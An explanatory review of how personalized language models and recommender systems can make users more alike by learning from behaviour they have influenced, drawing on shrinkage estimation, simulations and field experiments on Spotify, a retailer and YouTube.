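# Feedback loops that make users more alike when personalized AI models learn from people they influence

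## How a personalized model learns from people it also influences

Personalizing a language model means adapting its outputs to an individual user (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*). For example, a chat assistant might remember that someone is vegetarian, or stop using bullet points for a user who once complained about them. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability. Under personalization, that probability depends on the user as well as the words so far.

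The difficulty arises with new users, because the model has little or no history for them and has to start from its population prior, which is what most people like. That usually helps, but people adapt to the tools they use. If a newcomer with unusual tastes goes along with ordinary suggestions, their recorded behaviour will contain mostly ordinary choices. When a later version of the model learns from that record, it will appear to confirm the first guess. If this happens to enough users, people could grow more alike without anyone intending it. Whether real assistants have this effect is unsettled, and it depends on several conditions holding at once.

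### What counts as preference data

Preference data are records of which outputs people liked. Ratings are the most direct kind. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a dataset in which 1,500 people in 75 countries scored chatbot answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". A comparison takes less effort, because the user only picks one of two answers. When a user edits a draft, the differences between the two versions indicate what they prefer. Accepting a suggestion takes the least effort, perhaps one press of the Tab key when an email program offers to finish a sentence.

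These records differ in how much the model has influenced them. A sentence typed from scratch contains something of the user's own. Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion shows only that it was good enough, and a user who picks the better of two answers may have wanted neither. All of these records capture expressed preference (what the user chooses, rates or writes) rather than underlying preference, which is what the user would want without the model's influence.

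Developers often turn such records into a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a person would like a given answer. The usual rule for comparisons, which Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, also adopt, makes the choice depend on the gap between two scores:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

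If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person chooses either one is 50%. If one answer scores 2 points higher and β, which sets how consistent people are, is 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well. The standard version pools everyone's choices into one set of scores. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that if 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the pooled model learns to be direct with everybody.

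### Two ways to fit a model to one person

The simpler way changes only the text that goes into the model, without retraining it. A program stores facts about the user, or a short profile, and inserts them before each new request. Deployed assistants typically work this way, according to Kirk and colleagues in *PRISM-X*. In their own experiment, GPT-4o condensed each participant's demographics, stated preferences and past conversations into a brief description, which another model received before answering. A long history may not fit in the input, though, and Gârbacea notes that summaries lose detail. When the profile contains nothing relevant to a question, the model relies on patterns it learned from everyone.

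The alternative is to combine a reward model that all users share with a few weights specific to each user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes one such design. The shared parameters turn an answer into a list of features, and the user's weights set how much each feature counts. The design uses far more shared parameters than user weights because a new user supplies only a handful of examples.

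*LoRe* (2025) similarly learns a small set of basic reward functions from existing users, freezes them, and fits only the weights for mixing them to each new user. The weights must be non-negative and add up to one, so the model represents every new user as a blend of existing patterns. It can't learn a taste that no blend reproduces, however many examples the person gives.

The fine-tuned model in *PRISM-X* also builds each user's personal code out of shared components. Its generic code for strangers is almost literally a population prior, since it captures the preferences common to all its training users. When 530 participants returned after two years for a blind test, they preferred this model to one with a profile in its prompt, but it did only marginally better than a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings. This may be because the participants wanted similar things or because the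 method recovered little of what set them apart, and an average score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### The shrinkage formula

Statisticians have a standard answer to the problem of estimating one person's taste from thin data: pull the estimate toward the average of the group. The name for this is shrinkage. When tastes and errors both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the best estimate is

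estimate = ρ × user's signal + (1 − ρ) × population average

ρ = population variance / (population variance + noise variance)

The signal is whatever the user has revealed so far. Population variance measures how widely people's tastes differ. Noise variance measures how far a signal tends to differ from the user's actual taste because of haste, mood or a badly worded request. The personal weight ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the estimate that comes from the user's own data. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) derive the same formula in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* for an AI system that has to produce what a user wants from an imperfect description.

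A user's taste, for example in how long or how formal an email should be, might be 10 on a scale where the population average is 0. If the two variances are equal, ρ is 0.5, so a signal of 10 yields an estimate of 5, halfway between the user's taste and the average.

More data weaken the pull toward the population mean. Averaging four independent signals cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which raises ρ to 0.8 and the estimate to 8; nine signals raise the estimate to 9. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, give the version that market researchers use to estimate several of a shopper's tastes at once. With few purchases on record, a shopper's estimate shrinks to the population mean, and with many it approaches what the shopper's own purchases indicate. Shrinkage alone is therefore a temporary problem, provided the later signals still come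 from the user's own taste, but the feedback loop threatens that condition.

### Why it helps most people and misses the unusual ones

If the variance among users and the variance of the signal's error are both 25, people typically sit about 5 units from the average, and a single signal misses by about as much. Using the raw signal gives an expected squared error of 25 for every user. Shrinking it halfway toward the average reduces the expected error to 12.5 across the population. The expected error is 6.25 for a user exactly at the average, but 31.25 for a user 10 units away, and 25 of that comes from the shrinkage. About one user in twelve is more than roughly 8.7 units from the average and so gets a worse estimate than the raw signal would give. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, calls shrinkage a "deliberate bias", which statisticians accept because it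 improves estimates for the group as a whole.

In a classic demonstration from baseball, Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, used the batting averages of 18 major-league players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. The personal weight was only about 0.21. Shrinkage reduced total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the predictions for 15 of the 18 players. Roberto Clemente was one of the other three. He had hit .400, shrinkage lowered his prediction to .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season. Efron and Morris had deliberately included him as an extreme case. His earlier seasons already marked him as exceptional, but the formula used only his 45 at-bats and the group's results. When they limited how far an estimate could move from a player's own average, Clemente's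 prediction rose to .351, but the total error was somewhat larger.

Evidence about consumer tastes is more indirect. Liu and Zhang predicted the yogurt purchases of 98 shoppers. For shoppers with 11 to 20 purchases on record, the standard shrinkage method predicted the right brand 69% of the time, compared with 80% for a pretrained model with a more flexible prior. They attribute the difference to shrinkage distorting the estimates for atypical consumers. That is plausible, but they grouped shoppers by the length of their purchase history, not by how unusual their tastes were. Five of the 98 shoppers account for about 91% of the overall gap in one of the two accuracy measures, which fits the idea that most of the loss in accuracy falls on a few people.

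A better description of the population can reduce the damage. In an experiment by Puech and colleagues, language models played students who each asked a tutor 24 questions and chose between two teaching styles for each one. On one group of new students, starting each student from scratch removed 30% of the avoidable loss that comes from picking styles at random. Two methods that centred their guesses on a population mean removed only 23%, and the researchers suspect that the mean fitted these students poorly. Their own method, which also learned how students varied around the average, removed 48%. On a second group, of 350 different students, one of the mean-based methods removed 37%, compared with 27% for starting from scratch. A population prior can therefore help or hurt, depending on who the users are and whether the model estimates both the average and the spread accurately.

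Users also affect the size of the error. In the model of Castro and colleagues, each person decides how much effort to spend explaining what they want, the communication cost c. People with common tastes accept the default output, more unusual people explain more, and the most unusual give up on the AI and do the task alone. The mismatch is worst for people in between, whom the default fits badly, but not badly enough for correcting it to seem worth the effort. The model assumes that users know how the AI will respond and weigh the effort rationally, which is optimistic for someone writing a quick email. Even so, anyone looking for the effect may not find it among the people furthest from the average.

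### The four links

Up to this point the model has only made an error about the user. The error becomes a loop when four things happen in sequence:

1. The model pulls its output toward the average. The user wants 10 and gets 5.
2. The user takes some of it on. Uptake, λ, is how far the user's behaviour moves toward what the model offers. At λ = 0.5 the user moves halfway and writes or chooses at 7.5.
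3. The changed behaviour becomes data. A log records 7.5, and nothing in it shows that the user, left alone, would have gone to 10.
4. The next model starts from those data. If it weighs a single signal of 7.5 the way the old model weighed 10, it puts the user at 3.75.

The final step depends on which signals the system keeps. If it keeps both, their average is 8.75 and the personal weight is two thirds, so the model's estimate improves from 5 to about 5.8. With two uninfluenced signals, it would have reached 6.7. In this example, the loop slows the learning but doesn't reverse it. The result over many rounds depends on ρ, λ and which data each new version uses.

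"The next model" can be the same model with new context. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) hypothesizes that an updated memory, or just the earlier part of a conversation, can carry the user's altered behaviour into an assistant's next answer, but it reports no measured effect. Influence can also spread through the pooled data of all users. If many users drift inward, the next population prior has a smaller variance, which lowers ρ and strengthens the pull on the next new user. Castro and colleagues study this case by using one period's outputs as the AI's prior in the next.

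*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) describes both routes in one set of equations for writing style. All writers start with the same model. Each writer's style moves toward a mixture of their preferred style and their model's style, where λ is the model's share. Each writer's model then updates on a mixture of that writer's own text and everyone's text, where ρ is the share of the writer's own text.

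The hypothesis fails if any link fails. A user with a long history may get an output close to 10 from the start. Another may rewrite the draft all the way back to 10. A provider may not keep the conversation, or may train the next version on text from people who worked without the assistant. The tutoring experiment by Puech and colleagues omits one link by design, because each simulated student's preferences stay fixed throughout the session, so uptake is zero. Its results are evidence about whether sharing data across users helps them, but not about whether it changes them.

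Users can grow more alike without a feedback loop. Thejaswi and colleagues show that a single shared model that never updates can still draw writers toward one style if they conform to it enough. Feedback loops have been studied for longer in recommender systems, where Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt showed in a simulation that training on behaviour shaped by earlier recommendations can make users more alike.

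### Outcomes that people confuse

Homogenization means that people's choices or expression become more alike. Suppose ten neighbours used to cook ten different Sunday dinners. Then they all start asking an assistant for ideas, and eight of them now make roast chicken.

Narrowing happens when one person's choices cover a smaller range over time. A cook who used to make Thai, Polish and Mexican dishes now makes only Thai, because the assistant remembers a liking for it. If the cook next door now makes only Polish food, both have narrowed, but their cooking has less in common than before. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, distinguish narrowing from users becoming more alike by measuring diversity within each user's consumption separately from diversity between users.

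The literature uses "homogenisation" loosely. Kirk and colleagues' 2024 taxonomy of risks mentions the "homogenisation of an individual's taste over time", which is narrowing, since it involves only one person. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a form of narrowing. It scores models on how many of the useful options they include in an answer. GPT-5.4-mini scored 86.5 without personalization, 85.1 with retrieved history alone, and 46.9 with a user profile. The missing options varied between groups of users, so the same personalization could make groups less alike. The scores don't measure what people would go on to choose.

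Movement toward extremes is the opposite of shrinkage. For example, someone who likes fairly hot food starts at 10, gets a slightly hotter recipe each week, and ends up at 14. Kirk and colleagues list polarisation, the division of people into opposing camps, as a separate risk. A system that polarised its users would also be failing them, but a remedy for the pull toward the average, such as giving more weight to a person's own recent behaviour, could make polarisation worse.

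In all of these outcomes, a user's answers can change without their taste changing. A man who has always signed his emails "Cheers" accepts the assistant's "Best regards" because it is already there, but he still writes "Cheers" on birthday cards. Only his expressed preference has changed, not his underlying one. After a year of accepting the same suggestion, his colleague's underlying preference has changed too, and she now writes "Best regards" by hand and finds "Cheers" a bit much.

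Thejaswi et al. assume the first case throughout. Each author in their model has a fixed preferred style and drifts back to it if the pressure to conform drops to zero. Real people's tastes may be less stable. The email log looks the same for both colleagues, so we need evidence of what each does when the assistant is off to tell them apart.

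## What recommender systems showed about data shaped by earlier recommendations

A recommender system chooses which items, such as films, songs or products, to show a user. Companies like Netflix and Amazon regularly retrain these systems on what people clicked, watched or bought, which can start the same four-link loop. Researchers have studied this loop with simulations, mathematical models and field experiments, and their results don't all agree.

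### Algorithmic confounding

Suppose a woman watches three crime dramas in a week. She may love crime dramas, or the service may have filled the top row of her screen with them. The log contains the same three titles either way. If the company trains its next model on that log as if she had chosen freely, the model will recommend more crime dramas and she will probably watch some of them. Algorithmic confounding is the practice of training or testing a model on behaviour that an earlier version influenced, as if that behaviour were free choice.

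Earlier recommendations distort testing as much as training. Developers usually hide part of the log from a new model and check how well the model predicts it. If the old system shaped the log, a new system that resembles the old one scores better, whether or not it serves users better. Many researchers test models on ratings from the film site MovieLens, which recommends films by collaborative filtering, or suggesting what people with similar histories chose. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) therefore expect other collaborative filters to do well on MovieLens data.

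This is a serious problem for unusual users, because a model that treats them as ordinary can pass the test if an earlier model had already steered them toward ordinary choices. Chaney and colleagues advise companies to record what the system recommended alongside what the user did. Without that record, an analyst is unlikely to be able to separate what users like from what the system led them to choose.

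### A simulation with fixed tastes

In a real service, nobody knows what users would have chosen without recommendations. Chaney and colleagues therefore simulated a community in which they set everyone's tastes. It had 100 users, and ten new items arrived at each step. Every user picked one item per step and never picked the same item twice. They ran each simulation in ten randomly generated worlds and averaged the results.

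A user's taste and an item's attributes together determined the item's utility, meaning how much that user would get out of it. Users were good judges of this, and on average knew 98% of an item's utility in advance. They also paid more attention to the top of the list:

attractiveness of an item = known utility × rank^(−0.8)

In the simulation, an item ranked first keeps its full attractiveness, while the second keeps 57% and the tenth 16%. A user therefore picks the tenth item over the first only if it was more than six times as attractive to begin with. The simulation models uptake through this discount, so the list affects users' choices but leaves their preferences unchanged.

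Six algorithms took turns ordering the list:

- Popularity put the most-chosen items first, in the same order for everyone.
- Content filtering matched the attributes of items to attributes it had inferred for the user.
- Social filtering relied on the choices of the user's contacts.
- Matrix factorization, a common form of collaborative filtering, compressed the record of who chose what into a few numbers per user and per item, and predicted from those.
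- Random order ignored taste altogether.
- Ideal order ranked items by the user's true utility.

People with similar tastes should choose some of the same things. No company could build the ideal recommender, but it provides a baseline for how much their choices should overlap, given their tastes.

Chaney and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items that both users chose divided by the number that either chose. If two people have each watched ten films and four are the same, they have watched 16 different films between them, and the index is 4/16, or 0.25. The researchers paired each user with the one the algorithm represented as most similar. They then subtracted the pair's index under ideal recommendations from its index under the algorithm's recommendations. A positive result means that the two behaved more alike than their tastes warranted.

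In one version of the simulation, users saw only new items for 50 steps, then the researchers trained the algorithms once and ran another 50 steps. The extra similarity rose slightly after the training and then faded. In the other version, the start-up period lasted ten steps, and the researchers retrained the algorithms on all the data so far at each of the remaining 90 steps. With repeated retraining, every algorithm except random order pushed similarity above the ideal level, and the excess grew with each cycle without a matching gain in utility for users.

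Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random to test whether the whole community was becoming more alike. With retraining, every algorithm except random order again made users more alike than the ideal recommender did. Recommending by popularity had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest, with matrix factorization and social filtering in between.

Users who got less utility than others, relative to what ideal recommendations would have given them, tended to be the ones who had become most like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people suffer most when a few numbers can't describe their tastes well, which fits the unusual user at 10 on the scale used here. But their graph sorts users by utility rather than by how far their tastes lay from the average, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

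Users' tastes stayed fixed throughout this simulation, even if the log no longer matched them. The simulation therefore shows that retraining can change behaviour, or expressed preference, but it doesn't test whether retraining changes underlying preference. Without the recommendations, these users would have immediately gone back to choosing what they liked. The damage also looked repairable, because reweighting the training data in a preliminary test both raised utility and reduced the extra similarity.

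The two versions differ in more than retraining. The algorithms that trained once had five times as much start-up data, recommended for 50 steps instead of 90, and could recommend only items that existed before training. These differences may explain some of the contrast between the two versions. A cleaner test would have varied only the retraining.

### A replication and a one-line change

Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation with an open-source toolkit of the same name and ran 400 trials for each algorithm. They found the same broad pattern, and the extra similarity was much greater under repeated training than after a single training.

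The replication confirms that the published design can produce the effect, but not that most reasonable versions of it would. The team worked from the published description alone, which left many details open, such as whether a new item stays in a user's list after its first appearance. They tried various interpretations and chose the one whose results most resembled the original.

At least one reasonable way of pairing users for comparison doesn't show that recommenders make them more alike. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), from the same research group, report in *Simulation as Experiment* that they first paired users by their true tastes rather than by the algorithm's current estimate of those tastes, a difference of one line of code. With true-taste pairs, matrix factorization and content filtering made users *less* alike than the ideal recommender did.

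A small example shows how both results can be right. Ana and Ben love the same obscure documentaries, but the algorithm mistakenly groups Ben with fans of mainstream comedy, such as Carl, and recommends him the wrong films. The original measure compares Ben with Carl, who gets nearly the same list, and shows too much overlap. The other measure compares Ben with Ana and shows too little, because the same error gives them different recommendations when they should get similar ones.

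Neither measure tests whether people are converging on the population average, but the comparison of random pairs comes closer to doing so. It doesn't depend on an estimate of which users are similar, so the one-line change doesn't affect its result. That result is the most relevant one in the original simulation for a user at 10 who might be drifting toward 0.

Other simulations add to the disagreement. In one by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, which Winecoff and colleagues discuss, recommendations kept each user's choices from narrowing but made different users more alike. Another, by Mansoury and colleagues, suggests that feedback strengthens a bias toward popular items and away from what a minority of users want. Winecoff and colleagues object that each team defines homogenization and models users and items differently, so nobody can tell which assumption produces which result.

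The supply of items may also matter. Chaney and colleagues' simulation drew new items from a fixed distribution. Lucherini and colleagues extended it with creators who made more of whatever users had just chosen. Each creator's output narrowed under all the recommenders, including random order, and narrowed most under popularity and social filtering. An unusual user could lose out even if the algorithm made no errors, because fewer creators would make what they want. This need not happen, since creators who specialize in different things can still cover a wide range between them.

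The effect on users in this extension is unclear. Lucherini and colleagues report that the average distance between users' choices rose above the ideal level, and they interpret this as homogenization, but a greater distance would ordinarily mean that users had become less alike.

### When tastes move too

Recommendations might also change what people like. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model this by representing each user's taste and each item as an arrow of length 1. The angle between two arrows determines the user's affinity for the item. Affinity is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After each recommendation, the user's taste changes:

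new taste = old taste + η × affinity × item, rescaled to length 1

Here η sets how impressionable the user is. In this model, affinity is both the rating the user gives and what changes their taste. Users' tastes shift toward what they like and away from what they dislike, a pattern known as biased assimilation.

Suppose η is 0.5 and a user starts with an affinity of 0.6 for an item. Seeing it once raises the affinity to 0.75, seeing it twice raises it to 0.86, and seeing it five times raises it to 0.98. A user who starts at −0.6 ends up at −0.98 after five times, so a platform that shows both users the same item pushes them toward opposite extremes. Dean and Morgenstern took the rule from work on opinion by Hązła and colleagues, who showed that a population exposed to the same content splits in this way even if the content is chosen at random.

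In the four-link loop, users move toward the model's suggestion whether or not they like it. Under biased assimilation, a user who dislikes an ordinary suggestion moves further away from it. The same suggestion could then attract people with mild tastes and repel those with the most unusual tastes.

With personalization, each user sees the item closest to their own taste and drifts toward it, so people who share a nearest item become alike. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. To translate it roughly to the scale used here, imagine a catalogue with items only at 0, 4 and 8. Users at 7, 9 and 10 all drift to 8, while a user at 1 drifts to 0. Each cluster loses its internal variety, but the clusters stay apart. The user at 10 moves inward only because the catalogue has nothing further out. If it had an item at 12 and none at 8, that user would move outward.

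In this model, a recommender can also get high ratings without finding the best item for a user. It can repeatedly recommend any item with positive affinity, because repetition makes the user like it. As the ratings rise, anyone judging the system by them would think it was becoming more accurate, even though it had partly created the taste it appeared to have discovered.

Dean and Morgenstern propose a different goal, leaving the user's taste where it started. A recommender can approximate this by choosing at random among items that lie around the user's taste, so that their effects on it roughly cancel. The method requires a varied catalogue, and their proof assumes that users become less impressionable over time. The system must also infer the user's initial taste from reactions to recommendations that are already changing it.

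*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies a single user with a separate interest score for each item. The chance of a click follows the same S-shaped curve that reward models use for comparisons, so it is above 50% for any positive score. When clicks reinforce interest, each click raises the item's score a little and each ignored recommendation lowers it. If the score starts at 1, the user clicks more often than not, so the score tends to rise and further clicks become more likely. A score that starts at −1 tends to fall, which makes clicks less likely.

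"Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems" proves that, under mild conditions, a user's interest in an item that the system keeps showing will eventually drift arbitrarily far from where it began. This happens even if the system recommends at random, but the choice of recommender affects how fast. In simulations with 100 items, shown five at a time for 5,000 steps, better predictions sped up the drift. It was fastest with a system that knew the user's interests exactly, slower with algorithms that had to learn them, and slowest with random recommendations. With every system except the random one, the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items.

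The conclusion rests on the assumption that exposure feeds interest. People also get bored. In a simpler version of the model, Jiang and colleagues write

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

where b is a constant push. If k is positive, interest generally runs off without limit. If k lies between −2 and 0, it settles at −b/k and stays there, no matter how often the system shows the item. Whether a recommender drives someone to an extreme therefore depends on a fact about people, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't observe interest directly.

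Their model describes a single user whose tastes narrow and move toward extremes, so it contains no population average for anyone to move toward. Two people with identical tastes could end up with opposite obsessions because their first few clicks happened to differ. Some experiments have found that showing people a predicted rating shifts the rating they then give, which looks more like the uptake in the four-link loop than like either of these models. The choice between these assumptions matters because one predicts that people converge toward the average, while the others mostly predict that they don't.

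### What happened to real users

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app's home screen offered each of them ten "Podcasts to Try". For about half of the users, a neural network picked the podcasts from their music history and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. The neural network's suggestions thus gave more weight to personal data, while the popularity-based ones were close to a population prior for people like the user.

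Holtz and colleagues found that personalization on Spotify raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.9%. They also measured how evenly each person's listening was spread across Spotify's 13 podcast categories. Among people who played at least one podcast, this measure was 11.5% lower in the personalized group, meaning that individuals listened more narrowly. However, the distance between each listener's mix of categories and the average mix was 6.0% higher, so users differed more from one another.

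An operator who tracked only individual range would have seen a drop and might have concluded that users were becoming more alike. The result also depends on which users are counted. When Holtz and colleagues included everyone and gave non-listeners a range of zero, average range rose by 21%, because personalization led more people to listen to something. They therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast whichever group they were in, and found a fall of 11.3%, close to the original figure.

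Even among podcasts that people found through other parts of the app, such as search, the range per person was 3.3% lower in the personalized group, though differences between users did not clearly change. After the experiment ended, the effects shrank quickly and some disappeared, roughly as the assumption of fixed tastes predicts. But the exposure lasted only two weeks, and years of it might have a more lasting effect.

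An earlier experiment found nearly the reverse. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, studied 1,138,238 visitors to the Canadian website of a large retailer over two weeks in August 2013. Most saw no recommendations. About 137,000 saw a panel of products bought by people who had also bought the item on the page, and about 125,000 saw a similar panel based on views instead of purchases.

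Both panels concentrated sales in fewer product categories, and the purchase-based panel did so more strongly. Yet individual customers didn't buy a narrower range of products, and if anything their range was slightly wider. Lee and Hosanagar looked at which products people bought together and found that the panels led customers to products that were new to them, but led similar customers to the same ones. Niche products sold more than before, but popular products gained even more, so the niche share of the market fell.

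Fleder and Hosanagar had predicted this combination with a theoretical model in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009). Holtz and colleagues illustrate it with four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then gets all four to consume A and B. Each user now consumes two items instead of one, but all four consume the same two, and no one consumes C or D.

Only 16,774 visitors in the retail data, or 1.5%, bought anything, and most of those bought a single item, so the data are weak evidence about the range of things each person buys. Concentrated sales are also an indirect sign of homogenization. They make it more likely that any two customers bought the same kind of thing, but nobody measured what those customers would ideally have wanted, so the experiment can't show that anyone was worse off.

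Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict between the two experiments to differences in the algorithm, the setting and the measure of diversity. The comparison groups probably matter at least as much. Spotify compared personalized suggestions with bestsellers, which already make people more alike, while the retailer compared its panels with no recommendations. A recommender could easily make people more alike than no recommendations would, but less alike than a bestseller list would. Lee and Hosanagar considered using popular items as their comparison but rejected the idea because no retailer they knew of worked that way. An experiment with all three groups could test this explanation, but neither company ran one.

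On YouTube, the concern has been political extremes. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, had automated accounts (bots) replay the viewing histories of real users. Some bots then continued along the user's actual path, while the counterfactual bots switched to a fixed rule, clicking either the top sidebar video, a random sidebar video, or a random homepage video. The gap between the two kinds of bot estimates what the user's own choices contribute.

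Bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users, and the gap was widest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting that history within about 30 videos, while the homepage recommendations took longer. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, recommendations have played "if anything, a moderating role".

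This looks a lot like shrinkage. The people furthest from the middle got suggestions more moderate than the videos they chose themselves. Yet they went on choosing partisan videos, which suggests that they seldom followed the suggestions. The experiment can't test whether recommendations change people's tastes, because bots have no tastes to change. Politically moderate content also isn't the same as the average of what YouTube's users watch.

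### How much of the simulation's warning survives

On Spotify, more personalization made users less alike. This field evidence rules out the broadest reading of Chaney and colleagues, that personalized recommendations always make people more alike.

But none of these experiments gave the loop much chance to operate. Spotify computed its suggestions before the test and never updated them, and the shelf disappeared as soon as a user played or followed a podcast, so nothing a listener did could influence what the shelf offered next. The retailer retrained its algorithms every three days, but its two-week experiment allowed only about four rounds, compared with 90 in the simulation. The algorithms also learned from data on the whole website, including the 60 days before the experiment, and 77% of visitors during the experiment saw no recommendations. Most of the behaviour the algorithms learned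 from was therefore probably not influenced by the panels.

The retailer's sales became more concentrated with hardly any feedback, so a company that finds its users growing more alike can't infer that retraining is the cause. A single round of recommendations may be enough. To attribute the change to the feedback loop, the company would need to show that the effect grows more when it trains on behaviour the system has influenced than when it trains on behaviour the system hasn't.

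The simulation's warning applies best to a service that offers people something close to the average and then learns mainly from those people. Spotify's personalized shelf didn't meet the first condition, and the retailer only weakly met the second. An assistant resembles the bestseller shelf when it gives a 5 to a new user at 10, but it may resemble the personalized shelf after a year of accurate memories about that user.

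## Calculating when the pull toward the average feeds on itself

A feedback loop can make a model's guess about an unusual user worse for a few rounds and then level off. It can also continue until the guess reflects none of the user's own taste and everyone gets the same output, which is called collapse. For the user at 10, the assistant settles near 4 in the first case and ends at 0 in the second. A few short equations give the conditions for each outcome. They come from theoretical papers that don't estimate ρ or λ for any real assistant, so an operator can use them to decide what to check but not to predict what will happen.

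### A loop that settles

Thejaswi and colleagues represent a writer's style as a distribution over many linguistic features, but the logic is the same if style is a single number. Two rules take turns:

behaviour = (1 − λ) × taste + λ × model's estimate

model's estimate = ρ × behaviour + (1 − ρ) × average behaviour

Suppose the personal weight ρ is 0.5, uptake λ is 0.4 and average behaviour is 0. If a user's taste is 10, a model that has learned only from the user's uninfluenced work estimates it as 5. The user then writes at 8, which is 60% of 10 plus 40% of 5. The model learns from the 8 and lowers its estimate to 4, the user writes at 7.6, and the estimate falls to 3.8. Behaviour eventually settles at 7.5 and the estimate at 3.75.

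The loop has increased the shrinkage, lowering the figure from 5 to 3.75, but it can't lower it further. The model changes by half of any change in the user's behaviour, and the user's behaviour changes by 40% of any change in the model, so each round's change is a fifth as large as the one before.

Thejaswi and colleagues prove that the process always settles if every user keeps some weight on their own taste, meaning that λ is below 1. The resting point is

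behaviour = η × taste + (1 − η) × P

model's estimate = ρη × taste + (1 − ρη) × P

η = (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

where P is average behaviour and η is the share of the user's own taste that survives in what they do. In the full version, users and models adjust gradually. That affects how long the process takes but not where it ends.

| Personal weight (ρ) | Uptake (λ) | Behaviour settles at | Estimate settles at |
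|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

When ρ is 0, the model offers everyone the average, and only the user's own taste keeps their behaviour at 6. When ρ is 1, the user still takes 40% from the model, but the model is a copy of the user, so their behaviour still matches their taste. In the table, behaviour ends up closest to the average when uptake is high and the personal weight is middling. It reaches exactly 0 only if λ is 1 and ρ is below 1, because the user then adopts whatever the model offers and the estimate halves every round.

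These equations hold the personal weight ρ constant, so they overstate the pull toward the average for long-standing users. The shrinkage formula raises ρ as a user's data accumulate. With ρ at 0.9 and an uptake of 0.4, behaviour would settle at 9.4 and the estimate at 8.4.

P also depends on who resists the model's influence. Suppose 90% of users have a taste of 0 and an uptake of 0.8, while the other 10% have a taste of 10 and ignore the model. The average taste is 1, but at ρ = 0.5 average behaviour settles at 2.5, because the majority drifts toward a minority that never moves. The pull in this model is toward average behaviour, in which the tastes of people who don't conform have more weight.

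### How much of the pull comes from feedback

In the running example, if the personalized model had learned only from uninfluenced work, it would have stayed at 5 and the user would have written at 8. Feedback lowers the user's writing to 7.5. Of the 2.5 units the user loses, 2 come from ordinary shrinkage plus uptake, and only 0.5 comes from training on influenced behaviour.

When everyone shares one model, feedback may not bring people any closer together than a fixed model would. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that if all users have the same λ, two people end up the same distance apart whether the shared model never changes or keeps updating on what they write. At λ = 0.4, two people whose tastes start 10 apart end up 6 apart in both cases. Updating only moves the common norm. With personalized models at ρ = 0.5, the same two people end up 7.5 apart.

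This seems to conflict with the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, where repeated retraining made users more alike. But most of the recommenders in that simulation estimated each user's tastes, and choices the recommenders had influenced could distort those estimates. This can't happen in a fully shared model, because it doesn't estimate individual tastes.

Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers for 200 rounds, drawing each writer's λ at random between 0 and 1. They measured diversity by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of writers, which is 0 if all of them write in the same style. Diversity started at about 0.175. With ρ at 0, it fell to about 0.057, a loss of two thirds. With ρ at two thirds, a fairly high degree of personalization, it still fell to about 0.095, a loss of nearly half. With ρ at 1, it ended at 0.171, almost where it began.

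In these simulations, a shared model that kept updating left writers more alike than a fixed one did, because writers differed in how much they adopted the model's style. A fixed model whose style differs from the group's average draws the writers who adopt it most away from the rest, which keeps the group spread out.

Diversity also fell below its final level around the fifth round and then partly recovered. All the personalized models started from the same base, so they drew everyone toward one point before they learned how the writers differed. If real assistants behave this way, a company that compares users' writing soon after launch will overestimate the lasting loss of diversity.

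### Why people may conform more than is good for the group

The calculations so far treated uptake as a fixed trait, but people can decide how far to follow a model. Thejaswi and colleagues let each writer choose λ by weighing the benefit of a familiar, polished style (b), the downside of departing from their own style (c), and the value of standing out from other writers (θ). A writer who moves toward the norm also makes everyone else stand out less, but has no reason to take that loss into account.

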